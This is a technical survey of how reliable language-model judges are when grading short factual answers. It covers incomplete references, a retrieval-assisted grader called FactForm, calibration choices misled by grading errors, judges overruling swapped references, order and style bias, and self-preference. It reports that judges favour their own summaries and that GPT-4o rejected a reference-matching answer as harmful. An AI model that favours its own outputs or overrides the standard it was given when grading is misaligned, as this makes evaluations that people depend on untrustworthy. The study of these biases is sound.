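*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* tested nine graders under the factual standard. The researchers drew 998 EVOUNA answers, one per question, with equal numbers from each combination of dataset, QA model and EVOUNA label. EVOUNA therefore marks about half of them incorrect. They froze the graders and the analysis, scored every answer, and only then had people label 400 of them.

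The annotators, who never saw the references, had to record a source for each label and could not use language models. They found 272 answers correct and 112 incorrect. The other 16 gave no real answer or were impossible to decide. By a weighted estimate, about 30% of the answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect were factually correct, while only about 4% of those it marks correct were factually wrong.

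The labels are least certain on the answers that matter most, those where the automatic graders had disagreed. Kappa between the annotators was only 0.50 on these answers, compared with 0.85 on the randomly chosen ones. The annotators were also unpaid colleagues and acquaintances of the researchers. However, the main results held whichever annotator the researchers followed on the disputed answers.

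The table gives each grader's errors, using the versions of lenient and strict error for graded scores.

| Grader | Lenient error | Strict error | Balanced error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.010 | 0.821 | 0.416 | 0.584 |
| Token F1 | 0.069 | 0.666 | 0.368 | 0.806 |
| Answer contains a reference | 0.058 | 0.284 | 0.171 | 0.829 |
| BEM | 0.395 | 0.153 | 0.274 | 0.854 |
| PEDANTS | 0.318 | 0.164 | 0.241 | 0.850 |
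| Judge, five-point scale | 0.071 | 0.161 | 0.116 | 0.930 |
| Judge, score from 0 to 1 | 0.062 | 0.169 | 0.116 | 0.921 |
| Judge, correct or incorrect | 0.027 | 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.894 |
| FactForm | 0.073 | 0.082 | 0.077 | 0.985 |

Exact match (EM) accepts almost no wrong answers but rejects four out of five correct ones. The trained matchers BEM and PEDANTS instead accept many wrong answers. The binary judge rarely accepts wrong answers but still rejects about a fifth of the correct ones.

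Much of that strictness comes from the references. All three judges used DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, and their prompts told them to rely only on the reference list. An earlier set of answers included 26 that EVOUNA marks incorrect but people judged correct. Judges that saw only the references gave these answers average scores of 0.29 to 0.34, while judges that also saw retrieved facts gave them 0.65 to 0.78.

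The strict errors in the table would probably be lower in ordinary use. Because half the sample consists of answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, roughly 22% of the factually correct answers are ones that the references reject. If EVOUNA marked 80% of a QA model's answers correct and the rates of 30% and 4% stayed the same, the share would be

(0.20 × 0.30) / (0.20 × 0.30 + 0.80 × 0.96) = 7%

so incomplete references would cause far fewer false rejections.

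A reference can mislead a judge even when everything in it is true. In one test in *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, a judge checked sentences against an article. When a gold reference replaced the article, the judge flagged correct sentences as errors, probably because the reference covered only part of what the article supported. The judge scored 0.552 with the reference, no better than the 0.565 it scored with neither text.

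### How FactForm uses retrieved facts

FactForm, the last grader in the table, is the researchers' own design. It accepts a match with the reference and looks for other evidence only when there is no match. Grading an answer takes three steps:

1. A language model sees only the question and writes up to three Wikipedia searches. A program keeps about 4,000 characters of the results, and the model condenses them into a note of at most six sentences. If the passages don't settle the question, there is no note. The candidate answer plays no part in the search, so it can't influence which evidence turns up.
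2. The judge receives the question, the references, the note and the candidate, and fills in a form. It records whether the candidate commits to one answer, how that answer relates to the references, whether the note supports it and, if the note is silent, whether the judge's own knowledge does. It also flags any false statement about the thing asked.
3. A program converts the completed form into a score.

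The table lists the scores, how many of the labelled answers took each path, and how many of those answers people judged correct. The shares are weighted to represent all 998 answers.

| Result on the form | Score | Share of answers | Correct according to people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matches a reference | 1 | 55.3% | 98% |
| No match, note supports it | 1 | 6.8% | 81% |
| No match, note contradicts it | 0 | 19.7% | 9% |
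| Less precise than the reference, note silent | 0.85 | 0.4% | 88% |
| Only some of the items asked for, note silent | 0.6 | 0.6% | 67% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it correct | 0.75 | 2.2% | 95% |
| Different, note silent, judge unsure | 0.5 | 0.1% | 100% |
| Different, note silent, judge thinks it incorrect | 0 | 11.1% | 10% |
| Several answers without a choice | 0.25 | 2.1% | 69% |
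| No real answer | 0 | 0.8% | 27% |

If the judge has flagged a false statement, the program multiplies the score by 0.25. Call the result B. The judge also estimates the probability h that a careful fact-checker would accept the answer, and the final score is

s = 0.9B + 0.1h

The h term separates answers that took the same path. Removing it leaves the balanced error unchanged but lowers the AUROC from 0.985 to 0.949.

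The judge marks "Columbus" as different from the references, but the note supports the answer, so B is 1 and the final score rounds to 1.00. The binary judge gave the same answer 0. FactForm also gave credit for "Melbourne" as the place Dame Edna Everage comes from, although the reference was the suburb of Moonee Ponds.

FactForm's failures come from the same steps. On a question about which Beaufort scale number equates to a gale, the reference is 8, but the note loosely described a gale as spanning forces 8 and 9, so FactForm gave the wrong answer "9" a score of 0.98. On a question about which team is nicknamed the "Black Caps", the judge treated "New Zealand Cricket" as different from the national cricket team, and the answer scored 0.02, although the annotators accepted it.

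#### What the improvement comes from

FactForm's balanced error was 0.077, compared with 0.112 for the best other grader (95% interval for the difference: 0.019 to 0.050). Without the note of retrieved facts, its error was 0.087, so most of the gain came from the form itself, which also lets the judge use its own knowledge when the reference doesn't settle whether an answer is correct. Adding the note to the binary judge's prompt lowered that judge's error to 0.095.

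FactForm's advantage is mostly on answers that the references reject. On answers that EVOUNA marks incorrect, its balanced error was 0.156, while the three ordinary judges had errors between 0.316 and 0.346. On answers that EVOUNA marks correct, the binary judge did better, with an error of 0.192 against FactForm's 0.244. Few answers in that group are wrong, so both figures depend heavily on those few. But the binary judge also did better in the researchers' pilot data, at 0.046 against 0.069. It is hard to improve on matching answers to the references when the references are complete and current.

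FactForm's lead may also depend on the model that runs it. With GPT-6.1 Terra as the judge, FactForm had a balanced error of 0.071 on the 285 labelled answers that every method scored, compared with about 0.050 for the ordinary judges. The intervals for these differences include zero. This set was also easier, because Terra had declined to score many of the harder answers under the ordinary prompts. FactForm costs about four times as much, at $0.0034 per answer for two runs, and the extra spending may not reduce error on an extractive dataset with carefully checked references.

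### When wrong labels pick the wrong confidence rule

Grading errors can also affect decisions other than which QA model is best. A QA model can output a confidence level with each answer, and a system built on it might show only answers above some threshold. These confidence levels are often inaccurate, so developers use graded answers to decide whether to adjust them.

*When Answer Evaluation Misleads Confidence Selection* compares several rules for setting an answer's confidence. One uses the stated confidence unchanged, and another gives every answer the same confidence. The others adjust the confidence to fit graded answers, using a smooth curve (Platt scaling) or a series of steps (isotonic regression). People usually choose the rule with the lowest Brier score, which is the average squared difference between the confidence and the label (1 for correct, 0 for incorrect).

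Suppose a correct answer doesn't match the reference, so exact match (EM) labels it 0. The stated confidence is 1.00, and the isotonic rule lowers it to 0.72.

| Label | Stated confidence (1.00) | Isotonic rule (0.72) | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| EM: 0 | (1.00 − 0)² = 1.00 | (0.72 − 0)² = 0.52 | isotonic |
| Human: 1 | (1.00 − 1)² = 0 | (0.72 − 1)² = 0.08 | stated |

The wrong label rewards the rule that was less confident in a correct answer. In general, if rules a and b give an answer confidences p and q, a grading error shifts the comparison between them by

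−2(p − q)(grader's label − human label)

where a negative result favors rule a. Here the shift is −2(0.72 − 1.00)(0 − 1) = −0.56 in favor of the isotonic rule. Answers on which the two rules agree have no effect, however badly the grader labels them. What matters is whether the errors fall where the rules differ and whether they push in one direction.

In a pilot study, two language models answered questions from Natural Questions, TriviaQA and HotpotQA, and the researchers used exact match (EM) labels to fit and choose rules for estimating confidence in the answers. On 141 held-out answers, EM rejected 48 of the 115 correct ones and accepted none of the 26 wrong ones. The chosen rules beat the models' stated confidence by 0.239 Brier points when scored against EM labels, but were 0.103 points worse when scored against human labels on the same answers.

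With a threshold of 0.8, the chosen rules would have withheld 57 more correct answers per 100 while blocking only 8 more wrong ones.

The effect was much weaker when the researchers repeated the study on 255 new questions. The rule chosen with EM labels scored 0.121 points better under EM but 0.017 points worse under human labels (interval −0.031 to 0.060). The difference is clear only if the 32 refusals count as failures. The reversal is therefore well supported for the pilot answers but may not be common.

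Language-model judges did not reliably select the rule that was best according to human labels. The three ordinary judges selected it on the pilot answers but not on the new ones. FactForm selected it on both sets, although the researchers had used those answers to develop it. On the 998 later answers, FactForm selected a rule slightly worse than the best one.

### References that contradict the judge's knowledge

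FactForm benefits from the judge's own knowledge when a reference is incomplete. But that knowledge causes errors when the judge disagrees with a reference it is supposed to follow. In *Judging Against the Reference*, Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens by replacing reference answers with wrong ones.

The test used about 1,000 questions each from the open version of Natural Questions (NQ-Open), PopQA and the science dataset SciQ, plus 452 from FreshQA, which labels questions by how quickly their answers change. A random swap replaced the reference with an answer of the same type from elsewhere in the dataset. A plausible swap replaced it with a believable wrong answer written by GPT-5. GPT-4o then wrote one sentence giving the original answer and another giving the swapped one.

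Each question can therefore appear in four pairings of reference and candidate. In one example, the question is who Mowgli's main enemy is in "The Jungle Book", the original reference is Shere Khan, and the random swap is Bing Russell. The table shows how often four of the 13 judges gave the right verdict across the NQ-Open questions with random swaps.

| Reference | Candidate | Right verdict | GPT-4o | Qwen3 30B | Qwen3 30B, reasoning | GPT-5 |
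|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shere Khan | Shere Khan | correct | 94.5% | 98.9% | 99.4% | 99.7% |
| Shere Khan | Bing Russell | incorrect | 98.5% | 98.1% | 98.1% | 97.1% |
| Bing Russell | Shere Khan | incorrect | 91.7% | 88.7% | 83.6% | 92.6% |
| Bing Russell | Bing Russell | correct | 26.8% | 50.6% | 98.2% | 98.7% |

The accuracy gap is the average of the first two rows minus the average of the last two. It is 37.3 points for GPT-4o, 28.9 for Qwen3 30B, 7.2 for the version of Qwen3 30B trained to reason before answering, and 2.8 for GPT-5. (The published accuracies imply a gap closer to 8 for the reasoning version.)

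Most of GPT-4o's gap comes from the last row. The candidate answer there repeats the reference, so the comparison is trivial, but GPT-4o rejects almost three-quarters of these answers. The reasoning model and GPT-5 rarely make this mistake. Their remaining errors are mostly in the third row, where they accept a true answer that contradicts the reference, which would be correct under the factual standard.

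#### Evidence that parametric knowledge is the cause

To test what caused the accuracy gap, Lee and colleagues took questions where a judge's own answer differed from the original reference and made the judge's answer the new reference. On NQ-Open, the gap nearly disappeared. The judges could follow a replaced reference when it agreed with their parametric knowledge.

Plausibility could also explain part of the result, since a judge's own answer is never absurd. It can't explain all of it, because GPT-4o still had a gap of 13.0 points on NQ-Open with plausible swaps.

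Two other patterns fit the same explanation. The gap was larger when the swapped reference was a famous person, such as Dwayne Johnson given as the actor who played the Elephant Man, than an obscure one, because a model has more stored information that can rule out a celebrity. The gap was also small for fast-changing facts, about which models presumably have weaker beliefs.

#### Prompts that tell the judge to follow the reference

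The researchers tried four changes to GPT-4o's prompt. In the first, they warned the judge that the reference might differ from its own knowledge and told it to use only the reference. In the second, they gave it worked examples with swapped references. In the third, they asked it to write out its reasoning before the verdict, and in the fourth, they took a majority vote over several such replies. The table gives the accuracy gap in points.

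| Prompt | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| Use only the reference | 22.5 | 11.2 | 34.1 | 20.2 |
| Worked examples | 33.3 | 15.6 | 49.2 | 26.6 |
| Written reasoning | 40.3 | 8.1 | 66.2 | 17.8 |
| Written reasoning and voting | 42.7 | 7.1 | 65.4 | 11.8 |

The direct instruction helped most with random swaps, but even there it closed less than half the gap. As described earlier, Verga and colleagues similarly helped GPT-4 by telling it not to worry about outside truth.

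Written reasoning narrowed the gap for plausible swaps on all four datasets. For random swaps it widened the gap on three, including SciQ, where the gap rose from 48.7 to 66.2 points. The researchers read 50 cases in which reasoning had turned a right verdict into a wrong one, and in all of them the judge had overruled the reference. On a question about Mowgli's enemy, GPT-4o wrote that the reference was incorrect and that the answer should be Shere Khan, then rejected the candidate. Reasoning and voting improved small judges in the study by Kamalloo, Upadhyay and Lin, but their prompt invited the judge to use its own knowledge, which causes the errors here.

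#### Are more capable judges better?

Lee and colleagues conclude that the problem persists as models become more capable, but their results support the narrower claim that, among models not trained to reason, the larger one sometimes did worse. The NQ-Open column below shows this for Qwen3. The gap also grew for Qwen 2.5, from 23.7 points at 7 billion parameters to 30.4 at 32 billion.

| Judge | NQ-Open, random | NQ-Open, plausible | SciQ, random | SciQ, plausible |
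|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37.3 | 13.0 | 48.7 | 22.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 27.2 | 11.0 | 41.1 | 16.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33.4 | 3.5 | 59.8 | 13.2 |
| Qwen3 4B | 23.7 | 3.4 | 44.3 | 16.5 |
| Qwen3 30B | 28.9 | 5.8 | 49.3 | 19.1 |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning | 14.6 | 1.9 | 40.0 | 10.4 |
| Qwen3 30B, reasoning | 7.2 | 2.1 | 13.8 | 3.5 |
| GPT-5 | 2.8 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 1.3 |

The bottom rows contradict the broader conclusion. GPT-5's gap did not exceed 2.8 points on any dataset. Reasoning training cut Qwen3 30B's gap on NQ-Open by about three-quarters without making the model larger. Of the two reasoning models, the larger one did much better. Asking GPT-4o to reason often made it worse, so the training seems to matter more than the written reasoning. OpenAI hasn't published enough about how GPT-5 differs from GPT-4o to determine what fixed the problem in GPT-5.

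Reasoning training doesn't fully solve the problem for a small model. On SciQ with random swaps, the 4-billion-parameter reasoning model correctly accepted 92.7% of candidates that repeated the swapped reference, but correctly rejected only 24.0% of those that gave the true answer instead. It seems to accept an answer that agrees with either the reference or the facts.

#### Are the swaps too absurd to matter?

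Many random swaps produce absurd references. One says the University of California has 126 campuses, when it has 10. Another names Joyce John II, who is not a footballer, as the best goalkeeper of the 2006 World Cup. A human grader who saw such a reference might reasonably suspect a mistake in the dataset and ignore the reference.

Lee and colleagues reply that the judge should grade against the reference it receives, whether or not the reference is believable. This is a fair defence of the test as a measure of instruction-following. Some datasets also deliberately use invented facts to check whether a model answers from the passage or from memory, and a judge that overrules the reference would invalidate the result.

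The random swaps, though, are a misleading guide to errors on ordinary datasets. The plausible swaps look more like real outdated references, but even they show only what happens on questions where a conflict exists. On NQ-Open with plausible swaps, GPT-4o rejected about 29% of candidates that matched the reference. If 5% of a dataset's references conflicted with GPT-4o's knowledge in this way, and the QA model gave the reference answer every time, the QA model's score would fall by about 1.4 points. GPT-5 rejected only 0.4% of such candidates, so the loss would be negligible.

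A small check on ordinary references also suggests the failure is uncommon. *Clarify, Abstain or Answer?* (2026) reviewed 30 verdicts by Gemini 2.5 Flash and found one error, in which the judge ignored the reference and accepted an answer to a different reading of an ambiguous question. One error in 30 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from almost zero to about 17%.

### Conflicting evidence on newer models

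GPT-5's results suggest that newer judges will follow the reference. Sun, Bai and Dredze (2025), in *Task Matters*, warn that newer judges might instead get worse at this, based partly on how GPT-5.2 behaves when a passage contradicts what it knows.

One study first found out what each of six models believed, then gave it passages that agreed with those beliefs, contradicted them plausibly or contradicted them absurdly. When told to answer only from the passage, GPT-5.2 was about 31 points less accurate with absurd passages than with ones that matched its beliefs, the largest drop of the six. But when the task was just to copy a sentence from the passage, conflict had little effect on any model.

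The researchers tested GPT-4o as the judge. On 50 free-text answers, its average kappa with human graders was 0.79, compared with 0.90 between the humans. In one case the question was whether a toothache can be treated at home, and the reference was "Yes". The QA model had faithfully repeated a passage that recommended home treatment with sandpaper and motor oil. GPT-4o rejected the answer as harmful, although the answer agreed with the reference.

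The extension to GPT-5.2 as a judge is therefore an inference. Sun and colleagues also base it on the model's results when told to ignore the passage and answer from memory. A plausible contradiction in the passage cut its accuracy from 89.2% to 33.7%. This serious failure came from relying too heavily on the supplied text, which in a judge would mean following a wrong reference instead of overruling it. Comparing a short answer with a reference may also be closer to copying, a task in which conflict hardly mattered. Lee and colleagues' direct test of GPT-5 is better evidence about short-answer judges, although it covers a slightly older model.

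#### Too much trust in the supplied text

Later tests of newer judges on other tasks mostly find that judges trust the supplied text too much. In *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?*, Shah, Kakade and Patel (2026) asked judges to detect answers that cite a technical standard that a newer one has replaced. The judges saw the titles, dates and abstracts of both standards. In some runs they also saw a line from a record of replacements, from which the researchers had deleted half the entries. The table shows how many of the 24 faults with deleted entries each judge caught.

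| Judge | Documents only | Documents and incomplete record |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 23 | 1 |
| GPT-5.5 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 17 | 9 |
| Gemma 4 26B | 13 | 0 |

All four judges could find faults by reading the documents, but they missed many of them when given an incomplete record that listed the old standard as still in force. Warning the judges that the record might omit replacements helped Gemini, GPT-5.5 and Claude find most of the missed faults again, but also brought back false alarms. The warning helped Gemma much less. An incomplete list of reference answers could similarly lead a judge to reject a correct answer that it would have recognised on its own.

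Ma, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Judges Follow the Reference*, found the same tendency in judges that check the values an AI agent passes to a software tool, such as the ID of a rental car. When the correct value was visible in the judge's input, AUROC was between 0.92 and nearly 1. When the researchers moved it out of view and left a wrong value visible, AUROC fell to between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. A judge has no stored belief about an arbitrary ID that could conflict with the text it is given. This fits the smaller gaps that Lee and colleagues found for obscure names and fast-changing facts.

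In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), judges scored sentences that models had written from structured data, some of it deliberately false. The judges did not penalise sentences they believed to be false any more than human annotators did. *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment* (2026) examined judges on the task of matching records that describe the same thing. Changing a displayed label moved Claude Opus 4.7's scores more than GPT-4o's, but not consistently towards the label. Claude Opus 4.7, the stronger model, may simply have been better at noticing when the label was wrong.

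## Whether the order of items changes the verdict

In pairwise grading, the judge picks the better of two candidate answers. Some judges change their pick when the two answers swap places, a tendency called order bias or, in many papers, position bias. Most of the evidence comes from pairs of long answers. A judge that grades one short answer has no second answer to swap, but the order of the parts of its prompt could still matter.

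### The same two answers, swapped

*Large Language Models are not Fair Evaluators* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2023) compared models on 80 open-ended questions from the Vicuna Benchmark. The judge scored two answers from 1 to 10 in one prompt, then scored them again in the opposite order. The prompt included an instruction not to let the order affect its judgment. The table shows how often the model Vicuna-13B won.

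| Judge | Opponent | Vicuna wins when shown first | Vicuna wins when shown second | Conflicting verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | ChatGPT | 51.3% | 23.8% | 46.3% |
| GPT-4 | Alpaca-13B | 92.5% | 92.5% | 5.0% |
| ChatGPT | ChatGPT | 2.5% | 82.5% | 82.5% |
| ChatGPT | Alpaca-13B | 37.5% | 90.0% | 52.5% |

GPT-4 favored the first answer and ChatGPT the second. ChatGPT's verdicts in the two orders conflicted on 82.5% of pairs, more than the 67% expected from a judge that picked win, loss or tie at random. Verdicts can also change without affecting the win rate. GPT-4 gave Vicuna the same win rate over Alpaca in both orders because the four verdicts that changed cancelled out.

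Swapping the two answers often changed GPT-4's verdict when the scores it gave them were within a point of each other, but seldom when they were three or more points apart. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023) also found strong order bias in every judge it tested, usually towards the first answer.

These judges are long out of date. Shi, Ma and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger study, with 15 judges, 22 tasks and over 150,000 judgments. (Their paper is also titled *Judging the Judges*, but it is separate from the trivia study of that name, which is by Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues.) They measured:

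- repetition stability, which is how often a judge gives its most common verdict when it sees the identical prompt several times
- position consistency, the share of pairs in which the same answer wins in both orders
- preference fairness, which runs from −1 for a judge that always picks the first answer to 1 for one that always picks the second.

Capable judges usually gave the same verdict when a comparison was repeated in the same order, so chance does not explain why they reversed their verdicts when the order changed. The position a judge favored varied between tasks. The size of this bias depended strongly on the gap in quality between the answers and only slightly on their length.

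Part of that last result comes from the method, because the researchers calculated the quality gap from the judge's own win rates and counted conflicting verdicts as ties. If half of a judge's verdicts conflict, the win rate must fall between 25% and 75%, so the measured gap can reach only half its maximum. But Wang and colleagues' comparisons with Alpaca, a clearly weaker model, also support that result.

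### Grading both orders

The standard remedy for order bias is to grade each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a judge would give answer X 7 points and answer Y 7.5, but adds one point to whichever answer comes first. X then wins 8 to 7.5 when it comes first, and Y wins 8.5 to 7 when the order is reversed.

| Order | Score for X | Score for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| X first | 8 | 7.5 | X |
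| Y first | 7 | 8.5 | Y |
| Average | 7.5 | 8 | Y |

Each answer gets the bonus once, so averaging restores the half-point difference. If the judge names only a winner, there are no scores to average, so the usual rule is to declare a tie when the two verdicts conflict. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), for example, records a win only if the same answer wins both times.

Either rule doubles the number of judge calls. When a prompt contains more than two answers, Shi and colleagues rotate the list so that each answer appears once in every position, which takes three calls for three answers. Grading each pair once, in a random order, avoids the extra calls. The bonus then helps both models equally on average, so their win rates are fair, but many individual verdicts will still be wrong.

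Swapping the order improved agreement only slightly when Wang and colleagues compared two set-ups that each cost $6.38 for the 80 questions. GPT-4 agreed with the human majority on 60.9% of pairs when it graded each pair six times in one order, and on 62.5% when it graded each pair three times in each order, a difference of about one question. Most of the improvement over GPT-4's original 52.7% came from having it write an explanation before the scores and from averaging several replies.

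They also had people check the 20% of pairs with the most varied verdicts, which raised agreement to 73.8%. This figure is inflated, because the human labels for those pairs were apparently also used to define the right verdict.

#### When a tie is the wrong answer

Soumik (2026), in another paper titled *Judging the Judges*, tested the tie rule on five judges. The table gives their agreement with human labels on 400 pairs from MT-Bench, a set of open-ended conversations, and 200 pairs from LLMBar, in which one answer is clearly better but the other is superficially appealing.

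| Judge | MT-Bench, one order | MT-Bench, both orders | LLMBar, one order | LLMBar, both orders |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.7% | 83.5% | 76.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 58.8% | 74.0% | 70.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 66.5% | 73.4% | 62.3% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 68.0% | 66.5% | 60.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 68.2% | 80.0% | 78.5% |

Judging each pair in both orders, and recording a tie when the verdict reversed, helped every judge on MT-Bench and hurt every judge on LLMBar, though only Flash's gain on MT-Bench was statistically significant. Much of this difference comes from how the two tests treat ties. People called 24% of the MT-Bench pairs ties, while most of the judges called ties on only 3% or 4%, so extra ties could bring them closer to the human labels. On LLMBar a tie is always wrong, so the rule fails on every pair where the verdict reverses, whereas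 a single call would be right on half of them. Giving half a point for a tie would remove most of this penalty.

Ties are common with short factual answers. "1909" and "She was born in 1909" are equally correct, so a judge forced to pick one must do so on irrelevant grounds. Single-answer grading avoids this because the judge can mark both correct.

### How large is the bias in newer judges?

Soumik concludes that order bias is now negligible. The paper's bias score is the share of verdicts for the first answer minus the share for the second. Its absolute value was at most 0.04 for all five judges.

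That test used 50 pairs of identical answers and allowed ties. It is a mild test because a judge that detects the match can call a tie. Order mattered more when the same judges compared different answers. On MT-Bench, grading both orders raised the share of ties by 8 to 17 percentage points, mostly because the two orders produced conflicting verdicts. Soumik calls this position sensitivity, to distinguish it from a consistent preference for one position.

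In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) tested 21 judges on 2,391 MT-Bench comparisons. They showed each pair in both orders and measured how far the first position's share of wins was from 50%. The table gives eight of the results.

| Judge | Distance from 50% |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.2 points |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.4 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.1 points |
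| GPT-4o | 4.5 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 8.3 points |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 9.4 points |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 12.5 points |
| Qwen 3 8B | 19.2 points |

Leaving ties aside, a judge that picks the same answer in both orders gives each position one win, so only reversed verdicts can move the share away from 50%. Gemini 2.5 Flash's 12.5-point deviation therefore means that it reversed its verdict on at least 25% of pairs. On Soumik's scale this would be a bias of 0.25, compared with at most 0.04 for the same model on identical answers. A judge that deviates by only 0.2 points may still reverse many verdicts, if the reversals favor each position about equally often.

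A newer model isn't always steadier, since GPT-5.4 did worse than GPT-4o. Repeating the same prompt doesn't reveal order bias, because a judge can be consistently biased. Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen 3 8B were among the most biased judges, but their test–retest reliability was above 0.95.

The bias also depends on the task. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only mildly biased on MT-Bench, but on SummEval, a dataset of news summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) recorded 908 pairs on which the model's verdict depended on the order. The model chose whichever summary came second in 794 of those pairs and whichever came first in one. Some small judges are much less consistent. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) swapped the order within 1,120 pairs and found conflicting verdicts on 25.3% of them for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, 44.4% for Qwen3 4B and 76.2% for Llama 3 8B.

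#### Order compared with style

Soumik's judges were much more sensitive to formatting. They compared pairs of answers with the same content, one in Markdown (headings, bullet points and bold type) and one in plain prose. The bias towards Markdown, averaged over both orders, was 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 0.72 for Flash, 0.68 for Claude, 0.40 for Llama and 0.10 for GPT-4o. Two people who looked at 30 of the pairs chose Markdown 57% of the time, while every judge except GPT-4o chose it in 73% to 97% of those pairs.

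The comparison with 0.04 makes the two biases look more different than they are, because judges had a visible difference to react to in the style test but not in the order test. Style is still a serious problem in pairwise grading of long answers.

Style should matter less for short answers. The 50 questions in the style test covered mathematics, coding, creative writing, instruction following and factual questions. The ten factual questions are the closest to extractive question answering, and the bias on them was high, from 0.40 to 1.00. But those answers were long enough to format in two ways, while a one-word answer such as "gravity" leaves no room for headings or bullet points. The judges also had to choose between two answers without a reference. Style should have less influence on a judge that only checks whether "gravity" matches the reference, although it could matter again if a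 QA model wraps its answer in a formatted explanation. Soumik did not test this.

### Where order can enter when one answer is graded

There is little evidence on whether order affects the verdict when a model grades one extractive answer at a time. The closest direct test looked at the order of reference answers in a list, and it used trivia questions.

#### Several references

Thakur and colleagues had each judge grade the same candidate answer to a question three times, with TriviaQA's list of accepted aliases in a different order each time, and counted how often all three verdicts matched. The larger judges were consistent, while the smaller ones, except Mistral 7B, were more sensitive to the order. A judge was more likely to accept an answer if the matching alias came early in the list.

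In one example, the question was what Aberdeen is known as, and the candidate answer was "Granite City". Llama 2 7B accepted it with one order of the references and rejected it with another, although "Granite City" was in the list both times. Running exact match first, as Ho and colleagues do, would prevent this error because the judge would never see the answer. It wouldn't help when the candidate is a full sentence or a paraphrase that isn't in the list.

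#### Reference before or after the candidate

Most prompts put the reference answer first. Han and colleagues averaged the scores from both orders, which guards against an order effect but doubles the number of judgments. The average doesn't show how much the order mattered, so anyone who uses this method should also report the two scores separately.

#### The order of the labels

A judge that chooses from a list of grades is in effect answering a multiple-choice question. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) tested whether the order of the options matters, using six judges on four datasets. The order of the score options had a statistically significant effect that differed between judges, and so did the order of the criteria in prompts with several criteria. The paper proposes varying the order so that every score appears equally often in every position, then combining the verdicts.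 With two labels this takes two prompts, one offering "correct or incorrect" and the other "incorrect or correct".

The effect of order may be small in practice. *Evaluating Scoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) found that changing the order of a scoring rubric, or the symbols used for the scores, affected scores somewhat but did not fundamentally change their overall distribution, except with Qwen3-8B, a small model. The score attached to a sample reference answer had a much larger effect, but that problem rarely arises in short-answer grading, where the reference is simply the correct answer.

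Both papers studied graded scores for longer responses. An arbitrary influence such as item order can more easily change whether an essay gets a 3 or a 4 than whether "1909" is judged to match "1909". Any effect on short answers is therefore most likely in borderline cases, such as partly correct lists.

#### Worked examples and batches

The order of worked examples could also matter, for instance if the last few are all labeled "correct". Ho and colleagues recommend leaving the examples out, which avoids any such effect.

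Some researchers might put several candidate answers in one prompt to save money, but this brings back the risks of pairwise grading. In *What Factors Influence LLMs' Judgments?*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) had four models compare two answers, then added a third and a fourth answer to the prompt. The additions changed some of the verdicts on the original two, most often for ChatGPT and least often for GPT-4. The researchers graded in both orders to cancel simple order bias, so the extra answers themselves seem to have influenced the models.

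On average the changes brought the judges closer to human graders, so the influence was not necessarily harmful. But the paper's questions asked for things like advice on working from home rather than short factual answers. For short factual answers, grading each candidate in a separate call keeps one model's answer from affecting another's grade.

#### Checking a particular judge

A researcher can test for order effects by reordering one part of the prompt and grading the same sample again. A second run of the unchanged prompt shows how many verdicts change by chance. Suppose that rerunning the unchanged prompt on 300 answers changes 3 verdicts, while reversing the list of references changes 12. If 10 of those 12 go from "correct" to "incorrect" and 2 go the other way, the QA model's score falls by (10 − 2)/300, or 2.7 percentage points. The researcher needs new human labels only to decide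 which order gives better verdicts.

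## Whether judges favour their own answers

Researchers often use the same model, or a close relative of it, both to answer questions and to grade the answers. The resulting scores may be too high because of self-preference, a judge's favouring of its own answers beyond what their quality warrants. Many judges do rate their own answers highly, but this can happen for several reasons:

- The answer is right. A strong model should accept most of its own answers.
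- The judge can't tell that the answer is wrong. A model that misread a passage when answering may misread it again when grading, and it would accept the same mistake from any other model.
- The answer is the judge's own, and the judge would have rejected an equally bad one from another model.

Only favour that depends on who wrote the answer is self-preference. Many studies do not separate it from the judge's ordinary mistakes.

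### Early evidence from news summaries

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (Panickssery, Bowman and Feng, 2024), GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 7B summarised news articles. Each model then chose between its own summary and one by another model or a person, and all three tended to pick their own.

The researchers had no human ratings of the summaries, but they point out that the self-preference scores of any two models added up to more than 1. If model A's score for its own summaries against model B's is 0.6, and B's score for its own against A's is also 0.6, at least one of them must be overrating its own summaries.

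The researchers suspected that the models were recognising their own writing. GPT-4 could tell its summaries from others with 73.5% accuracy. When the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to change how well they recognised their own summaries, self-preference rose and fell with recognition. In another test, the researchers labelled each summary with its author and then swapped the labels. On one of the two datasets, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 switched to preferring whichever summary carried their own name, but the swap made no clear difference on the other.

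The models were worse at recognising their own summaries when they were shown one at a time, as in single-answer grading, and Llama 2 then gave similar scores to summaries from all the sources. A short answer also contains far fewer clues to which model wrote it, since almost any model would word an answer like "gravity" the same way.

### A test on extractive answers

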